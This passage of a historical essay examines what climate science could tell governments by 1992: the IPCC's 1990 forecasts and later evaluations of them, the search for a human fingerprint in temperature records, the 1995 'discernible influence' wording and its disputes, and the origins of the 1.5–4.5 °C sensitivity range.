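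Hansen and colleagues predicted that greenhouse warming should be clearly identifiable in the 1990s, a bolder prediction than the IPCC's "decade or more". The ocean in their Goddard model could store heat, but its currents could not change. Bretherton and colleagues called this a "no surprises" ocean and showed that it affected the pattern of warming. The Goddard model warmed the Antarctic about as much as the Arctic, whereas models whose currents could change showed very little warming around Antarctica, because surface water there exchanges heat with the cold water far below.

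By 1990, only three groups had published simulations in which greenhouse gases rose gradually, as they do in reality. Groups in Britain and Hamburg were already working on more, and by its 1992 supplement the IPCC could compare several coupled models. The Hamburg group had run its model through scenarios based on the 1990 report. The panel found no reason in the new runs to abandon its estimate of about 0.3 °C of warming per decade for Scenario A.

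Sulphur made the larger difference to the scientific picture. The supplement reported that cooling by sulphate particles might have offset a significant part of the greenhouse warming in the Northern Hemisphere over the previous few decades. It also found that ozone loss in the lower stratosphere had a cooling effect roughly as large as the warming from the CFCs that caused it. The coupled runs included neither cooling effect. The panel also replaced its four 1990 scenarios with six new ones.

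Cooling by sulphate was a good physical explanation of why the world had warmed less than greenhouse gases alone would imply, but it also made the models harder to test. Since nobody had measured the cooling well, a scientist could reconcile a high climate sensitivity with the temperature record by assuming strong cooling, or a low sensitivity by assuming weak cooling. Negotiators in the spring of 1992 therefore had a more complete account of the climate than in 1990, but the forecasts were no more precise.

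### Scoring the forecasts

Two climate scientists, David Frame and Dáithí Stone, checked the 1990 forecast against its first twenty years. Frame's employer, Victoria University of Wellington, called the predictions "reasonably accurate" in its announcement, *Victoria climate change*. In *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers*, dana1981 (2012) went further and wrote that the study had confirmed the forecast, which is a little generous. The IPCC expected 0.7 to 1.5 °C of warming between 1990 and 2030. Half of that, for the first twenty years, is 0.35 to 0.75 °C, with a best estimate of 0.55 °C. The world warmed by roughly 0.35 to 0.4 °C in those two decades, so the forecast was right about the direction and order of magnitude, but the warming was at the bottom of the range.

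A climate projection can be wrong because the model's response to greenhouse gases is wrong, or because the gases did not increase as assumed. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues separated these two sources of error in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They took 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 and checked them against measurements up to 2017 at the latest. They compared both how fast the temperature rose and how much it rose per unit of forcing. They gave each projection a skill score for both comparisons, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change.

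For a single warming rate, 1 minus the score is roughly the size of the error as a share of the observed warming. The IPCC's Scenario A scored 0.63 on temperature, which means that it warmed about 37% too fast. Its forcing rose 55% faster than the best estimate of what actually happened. Suppose the observed warming from 1990 to 2017 was 0.18 °C per decade, which is close to what the main temperature records show:

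- A model with the right response to forcing, given forcing that rose 55% too fast, would have produced 0.18 × 1.55 = 0.28 °C per decade.
- The IPCC's projection produced about 0.18 × 1.37 = 0.25 °C per decade.

The response to each unit of forcing was therefore about 12% too weak (1.37 ÷ 1.55 = 0.88), and the excess forcing more than accounts for the whole overshoot. The same arithmetic for Hansen's projections gives a less uniform picture:

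| Projection | Warming compared with observed | Forcing compared with observed | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC 1990, Scenario A | 37% too fast | 55% too fast | 12% too weak |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 62% too fast | 97% too fast | 18% too weak |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 54% too fast | 27% too fast | 21% too strong |

Hausfather and colleagues attribute much of the error in Hansen's Scenario B to the forcing, especially from methane and industrial gases such as CFCs. On their central figures, the forcing accounts for about half of the error, and the rest comes from a model that responded too strongly to forcing. Hansen and colleagues had listed the model's sensitivity among their main uncertainties. The mismatch in response falls within the uncertainty of the observations, partly because that uncertainty is wide.

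The excess forcing came partly from climate science itself, not only from a failure to foresee economic history. The economist McKitrick (2020), replying to the evaluation, pointed out that a submodel turns emissions into concentrations and then into forcing. Only the emissions come from outside climate science. A physics error in the 1990 formula for carbon dioxide made the forcing about 18% too high. Scenario A, however, assumed that many countries would ignore the Montreal Protocol, and they did not. That difference is not a forecasting error, because the scenario described what would happen without controls.

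Measured temperatures were consistent with 10 of the 17 projections, while four projections had warmed too fast and three too slowly. Once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for differences between projected and actual forcing, 14 were consistent. Yet the average skill score was 0.69 by either measure, because the adjustment raised some projections' scores and lowered others. Several projections from the 1970s had got the temperature right because two errors cancelled out. They ignored the ocean's delay, which made them warm too quickly, and they ignored every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made them warm too slowly. The skill score also compares each projection with a forecast of no change, which is easy to beat in a warming world. Still, the projections, built in different ways over thirty years, did not systematically overestimate or underestimate warming.

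Later temperatures were closer to the 1990 forecast. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 about 1.55 °C above the 1850–1900 average, and 2025 about 1.44 °C above it. If 0.6 °C of that warming occurred by 1990, the top of the IPCC's estimate at the time, then the world had warmed by a further 0.8 to 0.95 °C, compared with the forecast of about 1 °C by 2025. The forecast of warming after 1990 was therefore good, although two hot years are a poor guide to a trend. The panel's equivalent forecast of about 2 °C above the pre-industrial level was much too high, because its model had already produced too much warming before 1990.

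### What governments could check in 1992

The negotiators had hardly any of this information. In 1999 British scientists forecast the global temperature with a model fitted to measurements up to 1996. According to Carbon Brief's *What does it mean when a climate model gets it right?*, the researchers regarded the sixteen years that had passed since then as about the minimum for a test. When governments adopted the convention, Hansen's forecast was four years old and the IPCC's was two, so by that standard they would not become testable until around 2004 and 2006.

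Governments could in principle have checked older forecasts. By 1992 Manabe's 1970 projection was 22 years old, and others from the early 1970s were almost as old. These projections did well when they were later evaluated, and they had been published when many people thought the world was cooling, so an evaluation might have impressed doubtful ministers. But Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic review of past projections before their own, almost three decades after the treaty. A review in 1992 would also have had to separate about twenty years of modest warming from natural variability, which the IPCC had just said it could not do.

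In 1992, governments therefore had a plausible projected rate of warming from the models and an honest account of what might be wrong with it, but the models had no record of successful prediction. Evidence from the real climate had to come from temperature measurements.

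## The search for a human signal in the temperature record

In 1990 scientists trusted the temperature record but could not explain the warming it showed. The IPCC found similar warming since 1900 in three independent sets of measurements, one from land and two from the oceans. It estimated that the growth of cities around weather stations accounted for less than 0.05 °C of the reported 0.3 to 0.6 °C of warming. Most mountain glaciers had shrunk since the late nineteenth century, and the sea had risen by one or two millimetres a year, as expected in a warming world.

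Carbon dioxide rose throughout the twentieth century, but most of the warming came in two periods, from about 1910 to 1940 and after 1975. Between them, the Northern Hemisphere cooled and the Southern Hemisphere's temperature changed little. Anyone who attributed the overall warming to greenhouse gases also had to explain why the warming had stopped for decades.

### How large a natural swing could be

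Wigley and Barnett treated detection as a search for a signal in noise. The signal was the change that models predicted from the enhanced greenhouse effect, and the noise was every other variation in the climate, including any caused by other kinds of human pollution. To claim detection, scientists needed a signal that was large compared with the noise and that no other cause would produce. A rise in the global average temperature met neither condition well.

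Some of the noise comes from the ocean. In 1976, the German climate scientist Klaus Hasselmann proposed that random weather can add up to slow changes in climate. A warm year leaves a little extra heat in the water, the next year starts from there, and a chance run of warm or cool years can raise or lower the temperature for decades. To test how large these changes could be, Wigley and his colleague Sarah Raper ran a simple ocean model for 100,000 years, giving it random yearly nudges that matched the real year-to-year swings in temperature. Chance alone produced trends of up to about 0.3 °C in a century.

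Volcanic eruptions, changes in the sun, shifts in ocean currents and other pollution could each have contributed to the warming. Wigley and Barnett thought these might produce a trend of another 0.3 °C. That would bring the total to 0.6 °C, the top of the estimated range for the observed warming.

Nobody could check estimates of natural century-long temperature swings against measurements. The thermometer record was little more than a century long, so it provided only one sample of such a swing, and it already included any human influence. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, compared the problem to working out the odds of heads from a single coin toss.

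### What the record implied about climate sensitivity

Wigley and Barnett also worked backwards from the temperature record to estimate climate sensitivity. They fed the known rise in greenhouse gases since 1765 into a simple climate model, tried several values for the sensitivity and compared the results with the observed temperatures. Assuming all other influences had cancelled out, the best match was a sensitivity of 1 to 2 °C, near the lower end of the accepted range.

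There was no good reason to think the other influences on temperature had cancelled out. Suppose the world had warmed by 0.45 °C, the middle of the estimate. If other influences had supplied 0.3 °C of that, greenhouse gases had caused only 0.15 °C. If other influences had cooled the world by 0.3 °C, greenhouse gases had caused 0.75 °C, five times as much. The implied climate sensitivity varies even more, because a sensitive climate lags further behind its eventual temperature. Wigley and Barnett put it below 1 °C in the first case and possibly above 4 °C in the second.

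The same thermometer readings were therefore compatible with either a minor problem or a very serious one. The modest warming was reassuring only if other influences on temperature were small or had added to it. Scientists knew little about those influences, but they had some reason to think that they were large and had reduced the warming, since sulphur pollution and volcanic dust both cool the surface.

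### Patterns that only greenhouse gases would make

Since the global average could not identify a cause, Wigley and Barnett looked at other predictions of the models. They found some agreement, but every comparison had a flaw:

| Prediction | Observations by 1990 | Why it did not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| The far north warms most in winter | Slightly more warming than the global average over the century, but only in winter and spring | Temperatures there vary more than elsewhere, and summers and autumns had cooled since the 1930s |
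| The stratosphere cools while the air below warms | Broadly as predicted since 1964, though the change from warming to cooling came at a lower height | Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere, and records above about 20 km were short and poor |
| The air holds more water vapour | A rise since the mid-1970s | The instruments had changed, and the rise in the tropics was too large for greenhouse warming to explain |
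| The sea rises | A rise over the century, uncertain by at least a factor of two | Any warming raises the sea, whatever causes it |
| More rain and snow falls worldwide | Long records from land only | The data were patchy and the expected signal was weak |

Scientists saw more promise in the fingerprint method, which compares the observed pattern of change with the pattern that models predict for one cause. The sun, a volcano and a greenhouse gas may all raise the global average temperature by the same amount, but the warming from each should be distributed differently across places, seasons and heights in the atmosphere.

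By 1990, four studies had compared observed temperature patterns with those predicted by models, with largely negative results. In the first two, Barnett, joined by Michael Schlesinger for the second, tested whether the observed pattern grew more like the predicted one over time. They found a marginally significant trend, but it was not robust. Benjamin Santer and colleagues, including Wigley, compared the temperature change between the decades 1947–56 and 1977–86 with a model's prediction for doubled carbon dioxide. The two patterns differed significantly in every month except February, and even then they shared less than 4% of their variation. In the fourth study, Barnett used the Goddard simulation in which greenhouse gases rise gradually from 1958, and found virtually no similarity between the simulated and observed patterns.

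Wigley and Barnett gave three possible explanations for the mismatch between predicted and observed patterns, which a sceptic could reasonably have taken as evidence against the theory: the signal might be absent from the real world, natural variability might be hiding it, or the models might have predicted the wrong pattern. They had independent grounds to suspect the last two. Three of the four studies relied on model runs that showed the climate after it had fully adjusted to doubled carbon dioxide, whereas the real climate had received a smaller push and was still adjusting. Nobody had yet run a full model of atmosphere and ocean with the actual history of greenhouse gases.

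The answer is sound, but if a mismatch could not count against the theory, these tests were too weak to provide much evidence either way. Wigley and Barnett accepted this and called the work exploratory. The case for greenhouse warming in 1990 still came from physics, and the pattern studies neither strengthened it nor weakened it much.

### The wait for an answer

Wigley and Barnett estimated that detection would come between 2002 and 2047. They required only another 0.5 °C of warming, without any test of its pattern. The dates depended on emissions, climate sensitivity and how quickly the ocean mixed heat downwards. For the late date, they assumed this mixing was twice as fast as for the early one, which slowed warming at the surface.

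The actual date fell between the two. The world went on to warm by about 0.18 °C per decade, so it took until about 2018 to warm by another half a degree. A government that insisted on this test would have waited about 25 years after Rio. The IPCC had noted in the body of its 1990 summary that by the time of detection the commitment to future climate change would be "considerably larger than it is today".

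### Hansen tells the Senate that the effect is here

James Hansen thought that human-caused warming had already been detected. He told the US Senate on 23 June 1988 that the world was about 0.4 °C warmer than its 1950–1980 average (Hansen 1988, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*). He put the probability of that much warming happening by chance at about 1%, and so was 99% confident that the warming trend was real.

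He made a separate claim about the cause, without attaching a number to it. He argued that the warming was about as large as his model predicted and that the details were beginning to match its predictions too, with a cooler stratosphere and more warming over land, at high latitudes and in winter. He admitted that these signs were "at best just beginning to emerge", then said that in his opinion the greenhouse effect had been detected and was changing the climate.

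Reporters merged the two claims. A news report in the Press Herald said Hansen saw only a 1% chance that he was wrong to blame greenhouse gases. According to an account published by the National Academies Press, others took the 99% figure to mean that the greenhouse effect had caused that summer's drought, which Hansen had never said. RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), a defence of Hansen by climate scientists, repeats the mistake of applying the 99% to human-caused warming.

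Many climate scientists thought Hansen had gone beyond the evidence, and some rebuked him publicly. Weart (2018), in *The Public and Climate*, attributes this more to his combative tone and the way the media took it up than to his explicit statements. After the hearing, Hansen had told reporters it was time to "stop waffling". A year later, the journal *Science* covered the dispute under a headline that set Hansen against the world. All Our Yesterdays' *June 2, 1989* (2022), a post on a climate history site, describes the article as a good summary of scientific opinion with a bad title.

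The underlying disagreement was about how much the climate varies naturally. A 1% chance is only as reliable as the estimate of natural variability behind it, and a few decades of measurements cannot show how far the climate drifts over centuries. Wigley and Barnett cited Hansen's work among the analyses that had found a statistically significant warming trend, but replied that changes of similar size and speed had happened before the twentieth century, when the enhanced greenhouse effect could not have caused them. Hansen was a listed contributor to their chapter.

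RealClimate argues that Hansen was correct to claim detection, and later research has borne out his conclusion that people were warming the climate. It is more doubtful that he had shown this in 1988. Nine years later, Schneider used tree rings, glacier deposits and ice cores to estimate that a natural warming of half a degree happened in perhaps one century out of ten. That made it 80 to 90% likely that something other than natural variability was responsible, which is strong evidence but well short of 99%.

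### What changed by 1995

In 1995, scientists had models that included sulphur, better estimates of natural variability and more powerful statistics, all of which they had lacked in 1990.

Models driven by greenhouse gases alone had produced about 1 °C of warming over the past century, roughly twice the observed amount. They also warmed the Northern Hemisphere more than the Southern, contrary to the measurements. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, which governments approved in November 1995, put the direct cooling from sulphate and other fine particles at about 0.5 watts per square metre, with perhaps as much again from their effect on clouds, compared with 2.45 watts of warming from long-lived greenhouse gases. When modellers added sulphates, the simulated warming came close to the observed warming, and the Northern Hemisphere no longer warmed more than the Southern. According to the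 AIP, some groups ran these simulations especially for the IPCC and finished them only just in time.

A critic could fairly object that modellers might have chosen an amount of sulphate cooling that made the global average fit. The pattern of temperature change is harder to match this way, because the short-lived sulphate particles cool mainly the industrial regions of the Northern Hemisphere, mostly by day and especially in summer. A modeller who exaggerated the cooling to correct the global average would have produced too much of it in those places and seasons.

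Longer runs of coupled models gave new estimates of how much the climate varies without outside influence, and researchers added evidence from natural archives. The IPCC judged from these archives that the twentieth century was at least as warm as any other century since 1400. Most studies that used the new estimates found that the century's warming was unlikely to be entirely natural.

The statistical advance came largely from Hasselmann, who worked out how to look for a fingerprint where the noise is lowest. In his method, the weight for each place is not simply the size of the predicted warming. In matrix form the weights are

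w = C⁻¹g

where g is the predicted pattern and C describes how strongly each place varies naturally and how places vary together. Take two regions that vary independently. Models predict 1 °C of warming in both, but the typical natural swing is 1 °C in the first region and 3 °C in the second.

- Simply adding the two gives a signal of 2 and a noise of √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, so the signal is 0.63 times the noise.
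- Hasselmann's weights are 1 for the first region and 1/9 for the second. The signal is then 1.11 and the noise √(1² + (3/9)²) = 1.05, so the signal is 1.05 times the noise.

Klaus Hasselmann's method gives less weight to regions with large natural variability, so they still contribute a little without obscuring the signal from other regions. Gabriele Hegerl, Hasselmann and colleagues applied it to surface temperatures and reported a probability of no more than about 5% that the warming of the latest two or three decades was natural. The result depended on an estimate of natural variability, which had to come largely from climate models because measurements covered too short a period. If the models underestimated that variability, the calculation would overstate the confidence that the warming was not natural.

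Santer and his colleagues studied how temperature changes varied with height. A brighter sun would warm the surface, the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, while greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. The observed pattern increasingly resembled the one models produced when they included both greenhouse gases and sulphates. The IPCC found the vertical pattern inconsistent with the expected effects of the sun and volcanoes.

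It also called the probability that natural variability alone had produced these matches "very low". Edwards and Schneider gave a figure of roughly 10% for the pattern taken by itself, which is not very low by the usual statistical standards. They thought the finding was justified because well-tested physics and other evidence about past climates also supported it. Someone who distrusted the physics would have found the 1995 fingerprints only suggestive.

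### Choosing the word "discernible"

Delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid in November 1995 to agree on the summary. Several, mostly from oil exporters and developing countries, objected to the conclusions of the detection chapter, and the delegate from Kenya proposed dropping the chapter from the report. The chair sent the objectors to work out new language with the scientists.

Schneider, who took part, recalled that the Kenyan delegate sat beside him, asked about models and statistics for hours, and changed his mind. Saudi Arabia had led the opposition but sent nobody to the group. When its delegates objected again in the full meeting, the Kenyan replied that he had managed to attend the group despite being his country's only representative, and that he now had no objection to the chapter. Schneider said this stopped the opposition from spreading, though he was not a neutral witness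 and quoted the speech from memory.

The delegates then negotiated the main sentence almost word by word. Weart, in *Madrid 1995*, describes how they considered the "weight" and the "preponderance" of evidence before settling for the weaker "balance", and chose "suggests" over "indicates" and "demonstrates". The draft had called the human influence "appreciable". Towards midnight on the last day, after the interpreters had gone home, Bert Bolin proposed "discernible", a word the British delegate had mentioned to him. The delegates applauded and agreed on the statement that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on global climate.

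Politics shaped this wording, in Weart's account by making it more cautious. The rest of the paragraph consists of caveats about natural variability and the effects of particles. The IPCC's *Detection of Climate Change and Attribution of Causes*, the corresponding chapter of the 2001 assessment, explained that these uncertainties had prevented a stronger conclusion. The 1995 finding also gave no figure for the human share of the warming.

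### The dispute over the detection chapter

Santer, the lead author of the detection chapter, revised it in early December, after the Madrid meeting. The following June, Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused him in the *Wall Street Journal* of making unauthorised changes. Seitz quoted deleted sentences and said their removal hid the doubts many scientists held. The Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, had already made the same charge. The timing mattered because governments were about to meet in Geneva, where the United States would announce its support for binding emission targets.

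The critics were right about some of the facts. Santer changed the chapter after governments had accepted it in Madrid, removing its concluding summary, and nobody sent the new version out for another review. The journal *Nature* called the lobby group's analysis politically motivated and largely false, but acknowledged that the edits might have subtly shifted the text towards the report's overall conclusions. *IPCC 1995 Scientific Assessment Highlights* (1997), a critical compilation of quotations, repeated the complaint about changes after approval.

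Santer and about forty colleagues replied that the IPCC's rules obliged authors to respond to comments, including those made in Madrid. The American government had asked in its review for the chapter to be modified after the meeting. Houghton, who co-chaired the working group, authorised the changes. No other chapter had a concluding summary of that kind, and this one kept its executive summary. The full panel accepted the revised report in Rome later in December, and no member government supported Seitz's complaint. Seitz had not attended the meetings, and he did not contact Santer before publishing.

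Edwards and Schneider found that the IPCC's rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after its acceptance. They called this a real flaw, though they thought the charge of fraud was a smokescreen. Schneider was not a neutral judge, since he had signed the reply to Seitz, but their admission that the rules were flawed gives their account some credibility. The IPCC later added review editors to oversee how authors respond to comments.

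The edits could not have produced the finding, even if every one had been improper. When governments in Madrid approved the sentence about a "discernible" human influence, the chapter still contained the passages whose removal Seitz objected to. The published chapter also still expressed plenty of doubt. The critics' compilation quotes its statements that attribution is difficult from global averages alone and that all attribution statements are "inherently probabilistic".

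### What later research made of the 1990 record

The panel's language grew firmer with each report. In 2001 it judged that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was "likely" due to greenhouse gases, by which it meant a probability of 66 to 90%. In 2021 the panel called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. It estimated that people had warmed the surface by about 1.07 °C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, almost exactly the observed amount, and that internal natural variability had contributed between −0.2 and +0.2 °C.

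The 2021 figures also show that the modest warming in the 1990 record, which had seemed to imply a climate sensitivity of 1 to 2 °C, was a larger warming partly hidden by pollution. The panel estimated that greenhouse gases had caused between 1 and 2 °C of warming by the 2010s and that other human influences, mainly fine particles, had cancelled up to 0.8 °C of it. Its best estimate of climate sensitivity was 3 °C. Wigley and Barnett were still right to be cautious about the cause, because scientists later concluded, as Weart notes, that mainly natural forces had produced the warming of the early twentieth century.

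In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) asked how early scientists could have detected a human signal if they had had today's instruments and models in 1860. They applied the fingerprint method to simulations of the period and found that the signal would have been identifiable by about 1885, in the cooling of the middle and upper stratosphere. With measurements from the northern mid-latitudes alone, detection would have taken until 1894.

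The researchers explain in *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, in Scientific American, that carbon dioxide rose by only about 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899. But natural variations in the stratosphere are small and have a very different pattern, so even a slight cooling stands out. The detection dates depend on nine climate models getting both the signal and the noise about right. In *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2026), the same group found that satellite observations agree with the simulated fingerprint, which supports the models on the signal. They also rejected a contrary claim in a US Department of Energy review of climate science.

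Wigley and Barnett had considered stratospheric cooling but set it aside. The records were poor, ozone loss also affected temperatures there, and they argued that a model could be right about the stratosphere, where the physics is simpler, and seriously wrong about the air below. This last point is a good reason not to infer surface warming from the stratosphere, but they also passed over the part of the atmosphere where the human effect was easiest to see. In the lower atmosphere, the same method detects the signal only in the second half of the twentieth century. The human effect was therefore probably already present in 1990 temperatures, but the records were too short and the models too crude to separate it from natural variability.

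## Expert judgment and disagreement among scientists

In 1992, governments could not determine from the temperature record or the models how strongly the climate would respond to greenhouse gases. In the first assessment, scientists had to judge what the evidence as a whole showed. They stated where they were relying on judgment, but not how likely they were to be wrong.

### Four headings and no probabilities

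In its summary for policymakers, the IPCC sorted its main findings under four headings:

| Heading | Example | What the finding rested on |
|---|---|---|
| "We are certain" | Human emissions are raising greenhouse gas concentrations, and this will warm the surface | Gas measurements and the physics of radiation |
| "We calculate with confidence" | Carbon dioxide has caused over half of the enhanced greenhouse effect | Forcing formulas applied to measured concentrations |
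| "We predict" | The world will warm by about 0.3 °C per decade under Scenario A | Climate models |
| "Our judgement" | Natural variability could account for most of the observed warming | Scientists' reading of short and ambiguous records |

The IPCC's overview of all three working groups used the same headings. These headings mostly describe how the scientists reached a finding, so they should not be read as a scale of probability. The panel put the observed warming under "our judgement" and the temperature in 2100 under "we predict", although it had better evidence for the observed warming.

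The panel also listed under the heading "certain" the claim that water vapour will increase as the world warms and will add to the warming. Most climate scientists agreed, but the best-known academic dissenter of the period attacked this claim.

None of the headline findings included a probability. The panel called the range around its warming forecast "a subjective assessment", and a minister could not tell whether the chance of warming faster than that range was one in three or one in a hundred. People who survey AI researchers now ask them for this kind of figure.

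In *Equilibrium Climate Change*, the assessment's chapter on doubled carbon dioxide, Mitchell, Manabe and colleagues graded their findings more finely, from five stars for virtual certainties to one for low confidence. They set the grades "subjectively", according to how well they understood the results, how well the models agreed and how much they trusted the models' treatment of the relevant process. Surface warming and stratospheric cooling got five stars. More winter rain in the middle latitudes got two. The range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for climate sensitivity got three, though the panel's forecast relied on putting the two ends of that range into the simple ocean model to produce the low and high curves for future temperature.

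### The Charney report of 1979

The range dated from 1979, when the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences for an independent check on the claim that carbon dioxide would change the climate. Nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days that July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The National Research Council published their findings as *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), which became known as the Charney report.

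The group had five simulations, three from Syukuro Manabe's laboratory and two from James Hansen's. Only one had appeared in print. The simulations produced between about 2 and 3.9 °C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide. The group put the most probable warming near 3 °C, with a "probable error" of 1.5 °C either way.

According to the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt in *Climate sensitivity* (2006), Charney got these numbers by averaging Manabe's 2 °C and Hansen's 4 °C, then adding half a degree at each end for error. Manabe remembered it the same way, and said Charney had thought half a degree was a not unreasonable margin.

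That makes the range sound more arbitrary than it was, because the group also had a physical argument. They estimated how much more energy the Earth would emit for each degree of warming once the main feedbacks had acted, and arrived at 1.7 watts per square metre, give or take 0.8. Dividing the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 4 watts, by this number gives the warming:

- 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 °C if the Earth sheds heat easily
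- 4 ÷ 1.7 = 2.4 °C for the central estimate
- 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.4 °C if the Earth sheds heat poorly

This is nearly the same range, although the margin of 0.8 was partly a judgment. High sensitivities are hard to rule out because, in this calculation, an error of 0.8 lowers the warming by 0.8 °C in one direction but raises it by 2 °C in the other.

Hansen (2024) recalls that Charney was happy to find the models disagreeing, because he could then examine how their different assumptions affected the result. Charney's group also reported that it had searched for any overlooked physical effect that could make the warming negligible and had not found one. This supports the finding that substantial warming would come more than it supports the exact limits of the range.

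The meaning of those limits was unclear from the start because the group did not define "probable error" in its summary. In statistics, the term traditionally marks out an interval with an even chance of containing the true value. If the group used it that way, it thought the climate sensitivity was as likely to lie outside 1.5 to 4.5 °C as inside. Later readers did not interpret the range that way.

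The Charney group also expected the oceans to delay the warming by decades, so people might get no warning until considerable change was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, drew the political conclusion in his foreword: "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The American government had this advice thirteen years before it signed the convention.

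### Why the range did not change

A second panel of the National Academies re-examined the Charney report in 1982 and kept its estimate. By 1990, nine modelling groups had run more than twenty simulations of doubled carbon dioxide, most of which gave a warming of 3.5 to 4.5 °C. Mitchell and colleagues warned that this agreement was weak evidence, because the models might share a mistake. Many of them, for example, kept the brightness of clouds fixed. Newer models that calculated how much water the clouds contained gave less than 4 °C, but some idealised tests suggested that cloud water could add to the warming instead, so Mitchell and colleagues did not change the upper limit.

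They also added up the feedbacks again with newer figures and got 1.7 to 4.1 °C. They concluded that nothing compelled them to change the accepted range. This conclusion put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a different range.

Most of the scientists declined to name a single best value for the warming that doubling carbon dioxide would cause. The panel needed one to draw its temperature curves and chose 2.5 °C, partly because the world had warmed so little. Sulphur pollution might have hidden some of the warming, however. The panel's best estimate is now 3 °C, the same as that of Charney's group.

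Several of the same people also took part in each round. Bert Bolin sat on Charney's group, edited a 1986 review that gave the same range and then chaired the IPCC. Robert Dickinson sat on Charney's group, worked out the range for Bolin's review and contributed to the 1990 chapter. Manabe was a lead author of that chapter. This overlap is not surprising, because they were leading experts in a small field, but it makes the agreement between successive reports weaker evidence than agreement between reports by different people would be.

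In a 1998 study, van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley called the range an "anchoring device". They argued that scientists kept the numbers the same while changing what they meant. In 1979 the range was a central estimate with a margin of error. By 1990 it had a different central value, and model results had gone beyond its upper end. The IPCC later acknowledged that its 1990 range had combined subjective and objective criteria and that nobody had defined how likely the true value was to lie inside it.

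Van der Sluijs and colleagues thought this vagueness was useful because modellers, economists and officials could all use the same three-degree span for their own purposes without first settling what it meant. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, a later review of such concepts, treats climate sensitivity as an especially stable example. But Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) warned in *The Limits of Consensus* that once policymakers have fixed on an agreed number, they may overlook extreme outcomes that the consensus leaves out or plays down. In 1990 those outcomes included any sensitivity above 4.5 °C.

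The unchanged range may also hide real progress. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, whom the website Skeptical Science quotes, thinks Charney's group greatly understated its uncertainty. If he is right, scientists in 1990 had better grounds for the same range than Charney's group had.

The IPCC finally narrowed the range substantially in 2021, giving a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C (a probability of at least 66%) and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. It could do so because researchers had combined three kinds of evidence: studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and past climates such as the last ice age. Not everyone accepts the result. Hansen and colleagues argued in 2023 for 4.8 °C, give or take 1.2 °C, according to the abstract quoted in *Climate Sensitivity*, a set of research notes. They relied on a revised estimate of how cold the last ice age was.

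### Asking the experts separately

The IPCC's scientists had to agree on a text, whereas in an expert elicitation each specialist answers alone, often by giving probabilities for different values of an uncertain quantity. CCSP (2008), a US government report on handling uncertainty in climate science, describes this as an advantage because group pressure cannot suppress extreme views. But Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against using the method as a cheap substitute for research. Millner, Calel and colleagues, in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, question its basic assumption that a set of probabilities can express what a scientist knows.

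Only one of the well-known surveys of climate scientists came before the convention. For *Climate Change to the Year 2000*, published in 1978, the National Defense University in Washington asked 24 climatologists from seven countries how much global temperature would change by the end of the century. Collectively, they thought a climate like that of the previous thirty years was most likely, and they leaned slightly towards warming. They saw a one-in-five chance that the change would fall outside the range from 0.3 °C of cooling to 0.6 °C of warming. The world warmed by roughly half a degree between 1970 and 2000, near the top of that range.

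A second panel judged the effects on crops. Stewart and Glantz observed in *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting* that policymakers in several countries had apparently read the study, but that nobody had critically reviewed how it collected and analysed the experts' opinions. By 1992 the study was also badly out of date, since it preceded the Charney report and most of the modelling.

Morgan and Keith (1995), in *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists at length and asked each for a full probability distribution for climate sensitivity. Fifteen gave average values between roughly 2 and 4 °C. The other gave about 0.3 °C and was very confident. On most other questions, Morgan and Keith found more disagreement than official assessments conveyed. The relative agreement on sensitivity may partly reflect anchoring on the range of 1.5 to 4.5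 °C, which all 16 scientists had seen in every major report for sixteen years.

For *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus asked 19 economists, other social scientists and natural scientists how much world output would be lost to climate change under three scenarios. For a warming of 3 °C by 2090, the median answer was about 2%, but individual answers ranged from zero to about 20%. The natural scientists expected losses 20 to 30 times as large as the mainstream economists did.

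Experts disagreed far more about the damage than about the warming. Apart from one outlier, the experts Morgan and Keith surveyed differed by about a factor of two on climate sensitivity. The comparison is rough, since the two surveys put different questions to different people, and any ratio looks large when the expected loss is small. But the gap makes sense, because climate scientists can rely on the conservation of energy, whereas anyone estimating damage in 2090 has to guess how rich people will be, how well they will adapt and what a lost forest is worth. Economists mostly trusted societies to adapt, while the natural scientists worried about ecosystems that could not adapt.

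Both surveys came too late for the negotiators, who had only the IPCC's ranges and no up-to-date expert probabilities for either the warming or the damage.

### The dissenters

Few scientists dissented publicly in these years, and most of those who did were American. The British climatologist Christopher Folland told Donella Meadows, an environmental writer, that a few extreme views had "taken center stage" in America and that no other country had anything like them. There was also some disagreement within the IPCC. The listed contributors to the chapter by Mitchell and colleagues include Hugh Ellsaesser, an American meteorologist who doubted the danger, and Mikhail Budyko, a Soviet climatologist who wanted to forecast regional climates from warm periods in the distant past. The panel rejected Budyko's method because no past period had been warm for the same reasons.

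#### The sun

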